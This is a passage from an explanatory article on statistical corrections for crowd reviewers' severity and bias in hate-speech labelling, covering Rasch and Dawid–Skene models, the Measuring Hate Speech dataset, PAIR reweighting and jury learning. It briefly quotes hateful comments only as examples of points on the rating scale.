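Here $x$ is the reviewer's answer, and the sums cover all of that reviewer's answers. For the reviewer with a 65% chance of saying yes, the variance is 0.65 × 0.35, or about 0.23. A yes adds about 0.12 to the top of the fraction and a no adds about 0.43. If the reviewer says no in about 35% of such cases, these contributions average 0.23 and infit is 1. Someone who clicks at random gives more unexpected answers and scores above 1. A score well below 1 means the answers are suspiciously predictable, perhaps because the reviewer favours certain options.

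A reviewer with an unusual threshold can still have an infit of 1 but might do badly on a test of agreement with the majority. This makes infit useful for a project that wants to keep unusual but careful reviewers. However, infit measures only how consistent a reviewer was during one batch of 26 comments, not whether the reviewer would have the same threshold a week later.

### What the project found

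The reliability of the comment scores was 0.94, so if the model is right, about 94% of the variation in the scores reflects differences between comments and the rest is estimation error. The researchers infer from this that the scale can distinguish five or six levels of hatefulness.

The reliability of the severity estimates was also 0.94. This figure is high when reviewers' severities differ by much more than the error in estimating them, so it is in a sense the opposite of a measure of agreement. Here it shows that the crowd workers had different thresholds and that the overlapping batches were good at detecting those differences.

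The questions fitted the model well. Their infit ranged from 0.85 to 1.10, and a related statistic that is more sensitive to isolated unexpected answers ranged from 0.89 to 1.19, both within the usual target of 0.7 to 1.3. The order of difficulty was also consistent with the researchers' predictions, which is some evidence that the questions measure what they were meant to.

The average scores of the reference comments rose across the eight levels as expected, but hostility scored close to dehumanisation, and violence close to genocide. For example, a threat to hang someone scored 2.55, while a comment saying that every member of an ethnic group in Los Angeles should be "deported or killed" scored 2.69. The researchers suggest merging each pair, which would leave six levels. The reliability figure implies that the scale can distinguish about that many.

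A reliability of 0.94 still leaves a lot of uncertainty about individual comments. The scores that the researchers used to train their prediction models had a standard deviation of about 2.1, so if 6% of the variance is error, the typical error is about 0.5. A comment with a score of 1 could plausibly have a true score anywhere from 0 to 2, on either side of the 0.5 cut-off. That is precise enough to study trends across thousands of comments, but a moderator deciding on this one comment would probably want more reviews.

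Kennedy and colleagues also tested whether a yes-or-no question could serve the same purpose. They compared reviewers' agreement on the hate-speech question with the final score and found a correlation of 0.60, so the yes-or-no answers explained 36% of the variance in the score. They conclude that the score contains about three times as much information as the yes-or-no answers.

This comparison is less impressive than it sounds because much of the scale, which runs from about −8 to +5, covers neutral and supportive comments, to which reviewers would all answer no. A platform that only removes hate speech doesn't need to know which of two harmless comments is friendlier. The comparison also combines two changes, because the score both uses ten questions and adjusts for severity. Comparing adjusted and unadjusted scores from the same ten questions would have isolated the effect of the adjustment.

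### How severity enters the prediction model

The researchers used the labels to train a classifier based on RoBERTa-Large, a language model from 2019. Most projects reduce a comment's ratings to one label before training, but this one kept each review as a separate example. A comment with four reviews appeared four times, with the same text but a different reviewer's severity and answers each time.

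The model receives the text and the reviewer's severity, and predicts how that reviewer would answer each of the ten questions. It can learn that reviewers with high thresholds tend to give milder answers to the same comment, rather than treating the difference as noise in the text. The researchers then use the Rasch equation to convert the predicted answers into a score, with the question difficulties and step thresholds they had already estimated. To keep the model's uncertainty, they draw many sets of answers according to the predicted probabilities instead of taking only the most likely answer to each question. Most of the benefit comes with the first 16 or 32 draws.

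A new comment has no reviewer, so someone has to choose which reviewer severity to enter into the model. Sachdeva and colleagues present this choice as a feature, because the model can produce the ratings of a stricter or more lenient reviewer. A platform could use this setting to make its policy stricter without collecting new labels.

A simpler model skips the ten answers and predicts the adjusted score directly. It needs no severity input, because the Rasch model has already removed severity from the score. The two approaches were about equally accurate:

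| Method | Correlation with the score | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Google Jigsaw's toxicity model | 0.655 | 1.904 |
| Direct prediction | 0.839 | 0.861 |
| Ten answers, then the Rasch equation | 0.843 | 0.849 |

Direct prediction was slightly better on another measure that penalises large errors more (1.078 against 1.117). The main benefits of entering severity and predicting the answers are therefore that a user can adjust the threshold and see which questions produced a high score. The large gap between these two models and Jigsaw's is weak evidence about bias adjustment, because Jigsaw built its model to predict toxicity, not this score.

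### Testing the claim about agreement

Reviewers did not agree much on individual questions. Sachdeva and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha below 0.5 for all ten questions, using the original answers. A project that required 0.67 would have rejected the dataset. Agreement was higher on the 70 reference comments, probably because the researchers had picked them as clear examples. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026), which applied the same model to AI reviewers, found alphas between 0.54 and 0.81 for humans on those comments.

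An alpha below 0.5 and a reliability of 0.94 are compatible because alpha describes single answers, while the reliability describes a score that combines many. Averaging alone can account for most of the gap. According to the Spearman–Brown formula, a standard result in test theory, the average of 40 independent answers has a reliability of 0.94 even if each answer has a reliability of only 0.3. A project could therefore reach 0.94 without adjusting for severity, so the figure does not show that the adjustment worked.

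The 40 answers aren't really independent, either. A reviewer who misses a joke will probably misjudge the comment on several questions. Some questions also overlap, and answers about violence and genocide correlated at 0.93. Kennedy and colleagues acknowledge that a "rater bundle" model, which allows for links between a reviewer's answers, would estimate reliability more accurately. If the answers contain only half as much information as the current model assumes, the error share doubles from 6% to 12% and reliability falls to 0.88. That would still be good, but it shows how much the estimate depends on the model.

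Even perfect reliability would not show that adjustment is better than a refined guideline, because the project had no comparison group of reviewers who received a detailed guideline and training. Without one, the researchers could not check which group's labels were closer to a trusted standard. The experiment by Röttger and colleagues suggests that such a guideline could have made a large difference.

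Paying 11,143 people $7 each costs about $78,000, or $1.56 per comment. A project that enforces agreement could pay for only one label per comment, but would also have to pay for writing the guideline and training reviewers.

### The reviewers who were left out

The project did not adjust for every kind of difference. It excluded 31.6% of its reviewers, in two stages.

The first stage removed reviewers with an infit above 1.9 or below 0.37, and those who reported an identity group in fewer than 20% of their comments. These exclusions seem well justified. At least six comments in every batch, or 23%, were about such a group, and the researchers expected about 70%. Most reviewers were near that figure, but a second cluster reported a group in only about one comment out of 26. Answering "none of the above" let a reviewer skip most of the questions, so it was the quickest way to earn $7.

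The second stage removed 853 more people. Some had skipped demographic questions, finished too quickly or appeared to be outside the United States, and others had an extreme severity. The researchers don't say how many were in this last group, but it was at most about 8% of all reviewers. Extreme severity may be a sign of careless answers. But a model that can correct for any steady threshold should not need to remove people for having an unusual one, so this exclusion fits poorly with the project's argument.

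The infit rule has a similar weakness. The model gives each reviewer a single threshold, so a reviewer who is strict about insults to one religion and lenient about insults to all others will appear inconsistent. The rule might exclude people with firm but unusual values along with people who click at random. The limits were loose, which reduces this risk.

The exclusions also make the project's fit statistics look better. The researchers fitted the model four times, removing more reviewers and merging answers along the way, and treated the last fit as their main result. This is normal practice with Rasch models, whose users expect data to fit the model and investigate whatever doesn't. But the good fit applies to the reviewers and answers that remained, and fit would probably be worse in a project that kept everyone.

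The published counts of reviewers are hard to reconcile:

| Stage or source | Reviewers | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Everything collected | 11,143 | 50,070 |
| Kennedy and colleagues, first exclusions | 8,472 | not given |
| Kennedy and colleagues, all exclusions | 7,619 | not given |
| Sachdeva and colleagues, corpus paper | 8,472 | 39,565 |
| Released dataset | 7,912 | 39,565 |

The corpus paper lists exclusions from both stages, but its count matches the one Kennedy and colleagues report after the first stage, so it may have repeated the earlier number. The release contains 7,912 reviewers, which matches neither count. The researchers may have applied slightly different filters for the release, but none of these sources explains the difference. Anyone using the data should cite the 7,912 reviewers and 39,565 comments that UC Berkeley released.

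About 10,500 comments also disappeared, and excluding reviewers can't explain most of those losses. If the project had removed 31.6% of reviewers at random, only about 500 comments (1%) would have lost all four of their reviewers. In many of the missing comments, reviewers probably saw no identity group and so left most questions blank.

The remaining comments average at most about three ratings each, instead of the planned four. The release contains 135,556 ratings, or 3.4 per comment, and the reference comments raise that average because each has more than 200.

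### Clearer answers would leave less to adjust

The merged answers suggest that part of the disagreement came from the survey. The researchers merged them because the fit statistics suggested that reviewers could not consistently tell some options apart. A comment can be insulting to five different degrees, but it isn't obvious what it would mean for one to "somewhat" call for mass killing. After merging, alpha rose for every question, especially inferiority, dehumanisation and violence. Some of that gain is automatic, since people have fewer ways to differ when a question has two answers instead of five.

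Kennedy and colleagues expect clearer, more objective answer options to reduce the differences in severity between reviewers and make the scores more precise. Sachdeva and colleagues, in their paper on reviewers' identities, similarly expect more precise definitions to improve the ratings. If they are right, some of what the model treats as a reviewer's personal threshold is a guess at what "strongly agree" means. The model can subtract the effect of that guess, but clearer wording would prevent it.

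So the claim that removing bias "supersedes" agreement holds only in a limited sense. The project showed that low agreement need not disqualify a dataset, and it used fit statistics to find problems with the questions without relying on an agreement threshold. But fixing those problems still means rewriting the questions, which a project seeking agreement would also do. A follow-up could randomly assign reviewers to the old or new wording and compare the spread in their severity, which would show how much of the adjustment made up for unclear questions.

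## When does the statistical correction go wrong?

Estimates of reviewers' error rates or severity can be wrong if reviewers don't behave as the model assumes. Most of these failures can be fixed, but only with extra labels, further assumptions or both.

### Too few reviewers on each post

In the first example, reviewers A and B flagged the same 10 of 100 posts, A alone flagged another 20, and neither flagged the other 70. Each row below gives error rates that would produce exactly those labels.

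| Posts that break the rules | A's sensitivity | A's specificity | B's sensitivity | B's specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 0.78 | 1 | 1 |
| 20% | 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 30% | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 1 |

In the top row, B is perfect and A flags too many posts. In the bottom row, A is perfect and B misses two thirds of violations. The labels fit both rows equally well, and having A and B label another 100,000 posts would not help tell them apart.

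The Dawid–Skene model has more unknowns than two reviewers' labels can determine. Two reviewers can produce four combinations of labels, but the shares of the four add up to 100%, so only three are independent. The model has five unknowns: the prevalence, and a sensitivity and specificity for each reviewer. Three reviewers produce eight combinations and seven independent shares, which matches the model's seven unknowns.

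Even with three reviewers, the model fits equally well with "violating" and "harmless" swapped, so the project has to assume that reviewers generally do better than guessing. Three reviewers also leave no spare information for testing the model. A fourth reviewer gives 15 frequencies for estimating 9 unknowns, leaving six to check the fit. To limit the cost, the project can assign four reviewers to a sample of posts and fewer to the rest.

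Three reviewers are enough only if their errors are independent given the truth. This means once we know a post is a violation, learning that one reviewer missed it doesn't change the chance that another did.

Suppose 10% of posts break the rules. Reviewers E and F trained together and always give the same label, while G works alone. E and F catch the same 60% of violations and never flag a harmless post. G catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of harmless posts. The model can fit E and F's perfect agreement only by treating both as perfect reviewers, so it would estimate a prevalence of 6%. It would also count the violations that only G caught as false alarms, and so estimate G's specificity as 0.91 when it is actually 0.95.

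Real reviewers are rarely identical, but training them together to raise agreement could make their errors more alike. Their errors also stop being independent when posts vary in difficulty, because reviewers tend to miss the same hard posts. Han and colleagues' model allows for this but adds at least one unknown for every post.

### A bias that every reviewer shares

Suppose again that 10% of posts break the rules, but half of the violations use coded language that no reviewer recognises. Reviewers catch 90% of the other half and never flag a harmless post. Their labels would look the same as those from a platform where 5% of posts break the rules and reviewers catch 90% of them. The model would estimate a prevalence of 5% and a sensitivity of 0.9, when the true figures are 10% and 0.45.

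Marquardt and Pemstein (2017), in *IRT models for expert-coded panel data*, discuss the same problem in expert ratings of countries. They call it inherently difficult to solve after the experts have given their ratings. They write that a project would ideally choose experts who are unlikely to be biased, or whose biases differ, but this is hard to do and to check.

The main statistical fix is to add anchor items with trusted labels. If a reviewer's true sensitivity is about 0.8, estimating it to within 8 percentage points takes about 100 known violations. If 1% of posts are violations, finding that many means checking about 10,000 random posts. All reviewers can label the same 100, so the search only has to be done once. A classifier could find likely violations more cheaply, but it might miss the same coded language that the reviewers miss. The people who supply the trusted labels also need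 to understand that language.

### Reviewers with no posts in common

Kennedy and colleagues could link all their reviewers because everyone read English and could label the same comments. A platform whose Arabic and Portuguese teams never see the same post can't link those teams as easily.

Software may still produce a comparison. *Linking essay-writing tests using many-facet models and neural automated essay scoring* describes the standard severity model, which assumes that the scores of the items being judged follow a normal distribution. If a project applies one such distribution to both teams' posts, it is in effect assuming that the two sets are equally bad on average. If the Arabic posts really are worse, the estimates will make the Arabic team look quicker to flag.

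That assumption is reasonable if the project assigns posts to reviewers at random from one pool. Large random batches should contain similar posts, so a difference in flagging rates must come mostly from the reviewers. Random assignment needs no extra labels, but it can't be used to compare teams that work in different languages.

The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) at the University of Gothenburg has a similar problem on a much larger scale. *The V–Dem Measurement Model* (Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the project has over 4,200 country experts. One question asks how free people are from political killings by the state, with five answers from "practiced systematically" to "non-existent". With rare exceptions, at least five experts rate each country in each year, and most of these experts live in the country they rate. Nearly all experts rate one main country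 for the whole period since 1900. Two experts on different countries may therefore have no cases in common, and they may disagree about how many killings count as "a few isolated cases".

V-Dem asks some experts to rate a second country over the whole period and others to rate several countries for a single year, usually 2012. Suppose an expert on country X gives it a 4 for 2012, and an expert on country Y gives Y a 3. If the second expert also rates X and gives it a 3, then that expert's 3 for Y may be equivalent to a 4 from the first, and the two countries may be equally free.

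One shared case is weak evidence, because the expert on Y might know less about X. V-Dem therefore also uses anchoring vignettes, which are descriptions of hypothetical cases. Since a vignette gives every expert the same facts, differences in the ratings should come mostly from how experts use the scale. This assumes that experts understand the description the same way and judge an invented country by the same standard as a real one. A platform could try this with translated posts, but an insult may lose its force in translation. Bilingual reviewers could also link two teams, if they use the same threshold in both languages.

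Long chains of links make comparisons less precise. If two reviewers are connected only through a chain of four links with independent errors of the same size, the error in comparing them is twice that of a single link. Several separate chains between the same reviewers would reduce this error. In the 2017 data on political killings, V-Dem's experts rated about two countries each on average, and Marquardt and Pemstein doubted that much more overlap was possible because experts' knowledge and the project's budget were limited.

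Marquardt and Pemstein tested whether such sparse links were enough by simulating ratings while keeping V-Dem's actual pattern of who rated which country and year. Models that corrected for experts' thresholds and reliability did better than simple averages when experts differed in these, and about as well when they didn't. This suggests that the correction carries little risk even with sparse links, although the simulation did not include a bias that all the experts shared.

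One model shifted all of an expert's thresholds by the same amount. A more realistic model gave each expert a separate threshold for every step between answers. It did better than the single shift when experts differed relatively little but worse when they differed a lot, probably because it had too many values to estimate from so few shared cases.

### Severity that depends on who is attacked

The Measuring Hate Speech model gives each reviewer one severity value for all comments. Sachdeva and colleagues tested this assumption on the project's data by comparing comments about Black people with comments about white people. They fitted the model separately to 19,686 ratings of the first kind and 7,333 of the second, and kept the difficulty of the questions fixed so that both fits used the same scale. For each of 4,276 reviewers who had rated both kinds, they calculated a "lean":

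$$\text{lean} = \text{severity on comments about white people} - \text{severity on comments about Black people}$$

A positive lean means that a reviewer is more likely to rate a comment as hateful when it is about Black people, because higher severity means fewer hateful ratings. The median lean was 0.35 for Black reviewers and −0.03 for white reviewers, a statistically significant difference. After allowing for how hateful the comment was, the median Black reviewer's odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers were 1.42 times as high when the comment was about Black people, enough to raise a 50% chance to 59%. For the median white reviewer, the odds were 0.97 times as high. Leans also differed by political ideology, religion, gender and sexual orientation, but not by income or education.

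The difference between the two groups of reviewers is more meaningful than either figure alone, because the model can't detect a bias against one target group that all reviewers share. If every reviewer were one unit more lenient towards abuse of white people, the model could fit the same ratings by giving all those comments lower scores. So the −0.03 doesn't show that white reviewers treat the two kinds of comment equally, only that their lean is about 0.38 lower than Black reviewers'.

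The estimates for individual reviewers are also imprecise. With 7,333 ratings of comments about white people, the 4,276 reviewers rated at most 1.7 such comments each on average. Much of the wide spread in leans within both racial groups must therefore be estimation error.

The obvious repair is to add an interaction term, $\beta_{jm}$, to the right side of the severity equation to adjust reviewer $j$'s severity for comments about group $m$. Sachdeva and colleagues fitted this model to the 27,019 ratings from both sets. Most reviewers' adjustments did not differ significantly from zero. Among those whose adjustments passed a loose test (p < 0.10), white reviewers were considerably less likely than Black reviewers to see hate in comments about Black people, and the reverse was true for comments about white people. These adjustments correlated at 0.77 with the leans from the separate fits.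 That is reassuring, but it is not independent evidence because both came from the same ratings.

Estimating a separate severity for each of eight target groups would be expensive. To roughly match the precision of the project's single severity estimate per reviewer, each reviewer would have to label about 208 comments instead of 26. At the project's rates, that would take six and a half hours and cost $56 per reviewer.

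The correction can also be repaired without extra labels by estimating one adjustment for each combination of a reviewer's race and the race a comment targets. Sachdeva and colleagues did this for eight racial groups, estimating 64 adjustments from 55,603 ratings. In most groups, reviewers were more likely to see hate in comments about their own group. The effect was statistically significant for white, Black, Asian and Middle Eastern reviewers, but not for Latinx reviewers, although they had supplied many ratings. This repair requires demographic information and assumes that everyone in a group is biased in the same way.

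A lean of 0.35 is smaller than the typical error in a single comment's score. Over thousands of comments, though, it could still distort a comparison of how much hate different groups receive.

*Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Thekinen and colleagues, 2022) combines group and individual corrections. Its model, GroupAnno, estimates a reviewer's sensitivity and specificity by adding up an overall average, an effect for each demographic group the reviewer belongs to, and an individual effect. This should help most with new reviewers, because the group effects provide a starting estimate before the project has many labels from them. To separate group effects from individual effects, a project has to assume something about the individual ones, such as that they average zero within each group.

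GroupAnno was tested on comments from Wikipedia discussions. The table shows the F1 score of a classifier trained on each method's labels. F1 combines the share of violations the classifier caught with the share of its flags that were correct.

| Task | Majority vote | Individual error rates | Group and individual effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggression | 0.953 | 0.957 | 0.961 |
| Personal attack | 0.955 | 0.960 | 0.968 |
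| Toxicity | 0.951 | 0.957 | 0.962 |

Adding the group effects raised F1 by less than 0.01 on each task, and the confidence intervals of the last two columns overlap. The test also treated the majority label as correct and used only comments on which more than 80% of labels agreed, which excludes the disputed comments where a correction for group bias should matter most. A better test would need trusted labels for those comments and a decision about whether to remove differences linked to identity at all.

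### Severity that changes over time

A reviewer may be strict on Monday and lenient by Thursday. Researchers in educational testing call this severity drift. Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, gave each reviewer a separate severity for each period and assumed that it usually stays close to the previous one:

$$\text{severity}_{t} \sim N(\text{severity}_{t-1},\ \sigma_r)$$

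The value $\sigma_r$ is small for a steady reviewer and large for one who drifts. Uto had ten people grade 134 student essays over four days, a quarter each day in random order. Most reviewers were fairly steady, but one reviewer's severity fell from 0.44 on the first day to −0.02 on the third, which more than doubled the odds of giving the higher of two neighbouring scores. Uto also told three other people to change their severity in particular ways, and the model recovered those patterns.

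The result depends on the amount of drift assumed in the model. In a simulation, assuming very little drift understated real changes, and assuming a lot made steady reviewers look erratic. Uto chose an intermediate amount by comparing how well several amounts fitted the essay data.

Uto's other simulations show what happens when a project collects fewer labels. The table gives the average errors for 500 essays, ten reviewers and five periods, on a scale where essay scores have a standard deviation of 1. "Linked" means the model ties each period's severity to the previous period's.

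| Reviewers per essay | Total labels | Error in severity, linked | Error in severity, not linked | Error in essay score, linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5,000 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 1,500 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.55 |

With two reviewers per essay, linking the periods made the severity estimates slightly more accurate than adding a third reviewer without linking, so linking replaced about 500 labels. However, Uto generated the data from the linked model, which favours linking. Linking barely improved the essay scores, reducing their error from 0.56 to 0.55 with two reviewers per essay. A project that mainly needs accurate scores would gain more from a third reviewer.

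None of this can detect drift that affects the whole team. If every reviewer becomes more lenient in the same week, the model's severity estimates will fall as if the posts had become milder. The project would need to repeat anchor items every week and keep replacing some of them so that reviewers don't rely on memory of their earlier answers.

*Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) describes a model that accounts for two other ways reviewers can change. A reviewer's severity can depend on the previous item, as when an insult seems mild right after a death threat. Reviewers can also get better or worse at telling items apart as they work, through practice or fatigue.

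One test of the model used data from 100 people who had each rated ten odours, including two anchor odours that linked the different sets. People's ability to tell the odours apart rose from 0.86 on the first odour to about 1.10 around the eighth or ninth, then dipped to 1.05. The evidence that one odour affected the rating of the next was much weaker. For some people the estimated effect was large, but its uncertainty range included zero.

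Letting severity vary by odour, and letting each question work differently for different odours, improved the model's predictive score by about 1,500 points. Accounting for both changes over time then improved it by only 14 more. If moderation is similar, a project should account for severity that depends on content before it accounts for the order of posts. However, rating odours is very different from rating hate speech, and ten ratings per person are too few to show what happens after a full shift. A moderation project could still make use of the warm-up effect with little effort by starting each session with a few practice posts.

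### Reviewers who measure different things

All the severity models above assume that reviewers would rank posts in roughly the same order if their thresholds and errors were removed. This may be false if reviewers have different ideas of what they are measuring.

In *Modeling Multi-Rater Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT*, Cucco, Fontanella and colleagues (2026) asked ten people whether each of 3,000 Italian social media comments about immigration was racist. The reviewers had little training, and nobody settled their disagreements. One called 379 comments racist and another 1,575. The reviewers' alpha was 0.389. A simple severity model can represent those differences only as different thresholds or random error.

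Cucco and colleagues instead used a model that can sort reviewers into groups and give each comment a separate score for each group:

$$P(\text{reviewer } j \text{ says racist}) = \Phi(\lambda_j \theta_{ig} - \gamma_j)$$

Here $\theta_{ig}$ is the score of comment $i$ on the scale of reviewer $j$'s group $g$, $\gamma_j$ sets the reviewer's threshold, and $\lambda_j$ measures how closely the reviewer's answers follow the scale. The function $\Phi$ converts the result into a probability. The model infers the number of groups from the labels.

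It found two groups, with six and four reviewers, whose scales correlated at 0.60. The ninth and tenth reviewers had nearly the same threshold (−0.09 and −0.12) but belonged to different groups, so they were about equally willing to call comments racist but often chose different ones. The first and ninth were in the same group but had very different thresholds (2.03 and −0.09), like A and B in the first example. A severity correction suits the first and ninth reviewers but cannot reconcile the ninth and tenth. The comments that divided the groups contained more political terms and often mixed opinions about the news with ambiguous hostility.

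Ten reviewers are a small sample for identifying two notions of racism. The model also assigns each reviewer to exactly one group, even if their views combine the two. The published comparison of fit tested whether the two scales should be correlated, but not whether two scales fit better than one. A project could check the result by having the same reviewers label new comments and seeing whether they split in the same way.

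The design needed 30,000 labels because all ten reviewers labelled every comment. Four labels per comment would have required 12,000. The project also ends up with two scores per comment, so a platform deciding whether to remove a comment must choose one score or combine them. Grouping reviewers by demographics would probably not have found the split with fewer labels, since all ten had similar backgrounds.

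## Who decides which reviewers are biased?

Choosing between Cucco and colleagues' two scores for a comment means choosing whose judgement counts. A team that corrects labels on a single scale makes a similar choice, sometimes without noticing, because it has to pick a reference point.

### Changing the mix of reviewers

Severity models often set the average severity to 0, so an "unbiased" reviewer is one who is as severe as the average reviewer the project recruited.

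Suppose a project recruits two kinds of reviewer, one quick to flag posts and one slow to, with severities 2 units apart. The first kind would call a particular post hateful 70% of the time, and the second 24%. The hate-speech question has a difficulty of 0.86, as before, and the platform removes posts that score above 0.5.

| Reviewers in the pool | Severity of quick reviewers | Severity of slow reviewers | Post's score | Result |
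|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three quarters quick | −0.5 | +1.5 | 1.2 | Removed |
| Half and half | −1 | +1 | 0.7 | Removed |
| Three quarters slow | −1.5 | +0.5 | 0.2 | Stays up |

Each kind of reviewer behaves the same way in all three pools. But when most reviewers are reluctant to flag posts, their standard becomes the norm, so the model attributes more of each yes answer to the reviewer and less to the post.

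Every other post's score moves by the same amount, so a researcher who only ranks posts would get the same order from all three pools. But a platform with a fixed cut-off would remove different posts depending on its pool. It could move the cut-off to compensate, but only after comparing its pool with somebody outside it to learn that the pool was unusual.

Models of error rates have a similar reference point, roughly the majority. If two thirds of reviewers read a rule one way, the Dawid–Skene model will tend to count the other third's differing labels as errors.

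Sachdeva and colleagues, whose paper measured how severity varies with the group a comment targets, avoid the term "annotator bias" because, they argue, it suggests a true answer that doesn't exist for hate speech. They use "sensitivity" instead, meaning that a reviewer is more likely than the rest of the pool to give a label. This word is fairer to a careful reviewer with unusual views, but it is still defined relative to the pool. Sachdeva and colleagues also welcome sensitivity that helps marginalised communities and reject sensitivity that reinforces white supremacy. Many people would agree, but no estimate of severity can show which kind a reviewer has.

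### Four reference points

Suppose 70% of a religious minority's members would flag a post that repeats a stereotype about them, and 40% of everyone else would flag it too. The platform chooses a reference group and removes a post if more than half of that group would flag it.

| Reference point | Share who belong to the minority | Share who would flag the post | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer pool | 5% | 41.5% | Stays up |
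| General population | 10% | 43% | Stays up |
| People affected | 100% | 70% | Removed |
| Policy experts | Irrelevant | Depends on the written rule | Either |

The reviewer pool is the easiest standard to use because it requires no demographic data and no argument about whose opinion should count for more. It is good enough for ranking posts, but it depends on who happened to be recruited. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, calculated that the people who labelled one large toxicity dataset were about 74% White. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) gives the example of older adults, whose views on ageing can differ from those of the mostly younger crowd workers.

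Using the general population's standard seems fair because a platform's rules apply to everybody. But a global platform would still have to say which population it means, since a standard typical of Brazil may not be typical of Japan. Representing a small minority in proportion to its size also does little to protect it. In the example, doubling the minority's share of the vote raises the result by 1.5 percentage points.

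Khurana and colleagues' argument for letting the people affected decide is that members of a targeted group notice attacks that others miss. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) adds that members of the targeted group often disagree with the majority of reviewers. It describes a model that first predicts which group a text targets and then how members of that group would rate it. The model predicted the group's combined ratings 22% better than a baseline that ignored individual reviewers. A project could also ask such people directly. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) set up one pool of African American reviewers, one of LGBTQ reviewers and a control pool of people who were neither, to compare their labels.

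But deciding who is affected can be difficult. If a former member of a church writes a post accusing it of covering up abuse, the author, the congregation and other former members all have a stake in whether the post stays up. As the previous section described, reviewers in most racial groups were more likely to see hate in comments about their own group, so if every group judged the posts about itself, the platform would probably remove more posts, including some that are merely critical.

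The case for policy experts is largely the earlier case for a common rule. There is also some evidence that the public values expertise. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) showed US Facebook users a series of moderation decisions, each randomly attributed to paid contractors, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. Participants considered the expert panels more legitimate than the algorithms or the juries, although the researchers had expected juries to benefit from being independent and democratic.

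The panelists in that experiment were specialists in fields such as law, human rights and journalism, so the result may not extend to a company's own policy staff. How legitimate people found a decision also depended more on whether they agreed with it than on who made it. A platform that adopts its experts' standard is therefore likely to get complaints from users whose standard differs.

### Reweighting labels to match a population

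Survey researchers routinely correct for having interviewed too many people of one kind. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, applied the same idea to reviewers. PAIR stands for Population-Aligned Instance Replication. It gives each group of reviewers a weight:

$$w_s = \frac{P_s}{S_s}$$

Here $P_s$ is group $s$'s share of the population and $S_s$ is its share of the reviewers. In the example above, the religious minority makes up 10% of the population and 5% of the reviewers, so its members get a weight of 2. PAIR then copies labels to match these weights, so each label from a minority member would appear twice in the training data.

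Eckman and colleagues tested PAIR in a simulation based on 3,000 real tweets. They drew 12 real labels for each tweet to estimate how likely a person was to call it offensive. They invented two types of reviewer, A and B, each half of the population. Type A was less likely than average to call a tweet offensive and type B more likely, by 5 to 30 percentage points.

| Training data | Labels per tweet from A | Labels per tweet from B |
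|---|---|---|
| Representative | 6 | 6 |
| Unbalanced | 6 | 3 |
| More unbalanced | 9 | 3 |
| Unbalanced, then adjusted with PAIR | 6 | 3, each used twice |

When the difference between the types is largest, the first unbalanced dataset would understate a typical tweet's offensiveness by about 10 percentage points. For example, if 55% of the population would call a tweet offensive, the estimate from the dataset would be about 45%.

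The researchers trained a classifier on each dataset and compared its predicted probability that each tweet was offensive with the share of real labels marked "offensive" for that tweet. The classifiers trained on unbalanced data were less accurate by this measure, and their errors grew as the two types differed more. The one trained on PAIR's data did about as well as the one trained on representative data. But F1, which depends only on the final yes-or-no predictions, barely differed between the datasets. PAIR would therefore be most useful to a platform that uses the probabilities, for example to decide which posts to send for human review.

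PAIR did not help when the researchers repeated the test with hate speech, which accounted for only 16.7% of labels. It did show some benefit on tweets that 40–60% of reviewers had called hateful. The mix of reviewers should matter most for these tweets, but there were only 360 of them.

The simulation also made the problem easier than it would be in practice. The two types differed only in how readily they flagged tweets, and the researchers knew everyone's type. A real project would have to weight by traits such as age or race, which helps only if those traits are related to the labels. *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) cites earlier work in which information about reviewers improved predictions mostly by helping models learn how individuals behave, and less because people in the same demographic group behave alike. Copying labels doesn't add any opinions, so if a project has only three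 reviewers from a group and they happen to be unusual for that group, PAIR will make them more influential.

### Choosing a jury

Jury learning lets the user of a classifier choose whose judgements it predicts. The user fills twelve seats by describing who should sit in each, for example six women and six men, or four people from the group that a comment targets. The software picks matching reviewers from the training data, predicts how each would rate the comment, and averages the predictions. It repeats this with 100 different juries and reports the median. If members of the religious minority held six of the twelve seats, the jurors' average chance of flagging the post about them would be 55%, so it would come down.

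Gordon, Patel and colleagues trained the system on 107,620 comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people. The 17,280 reviewers had also answered questions about themselves. The system works like a film recommender, which predicts a person's rating from that person's past ratings and from other people's. Nobody has rated a new comment, so a language model first relates it to comments that reviewers have rated.

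| What the model knows | Average error in predicting one person's rating |
|---|---|
| The comment | 0.90 |
| The comment and the reviewer's groups | 0.81 |
| The comment, the groups and the individual reviewer | 0.61 |

Knowing a reviewer's groups reduced the error by 0.09, and knowing the individual reduced it by another 0.20. This supports the objection to demographic weights and explains why the system predicts individual jurors instead of a typical "Black juror" or "conservative juror". The error fell most where the ordinary classifier had done worst. For Black reviewers, it fell from 1.12 to 0.65.

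The researchers then asked 18 people who moderate communities on Discord or Reddit to design a jury for an imaginary platform, and analysed 16 of the juries. On average, about three quarters of the jurors were not White, compared with about a quarter of the original reviewers. These juries reversed 13.6% of an ordinary classifier's decisions, mostly on comments the reviewers had disagreed about more than usual.

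Some of those reversals probably had nothing to do with who was on the jury. In another test, the researchers compared both systems' predictions with the average rating of ten real reviewers. Jury learning had an average error of 0.27 and the ordinary classifier 0.41, so the systems' predictions differ even when the reviewers are the same. A better comparison would run jury learning twice, once with the moderators' juries and once with juries that match the original pool.

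Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a user who selects racist jurors will get a racist classifier, and that a platform could blame the jury for decisions the platform should take responsibility for. They recommend publishing the jury's composition so that people can challenge it. Unlike real jurors, these never discuss the comment or even read it, so the verdict depends entirely on predictions of how they would label it.

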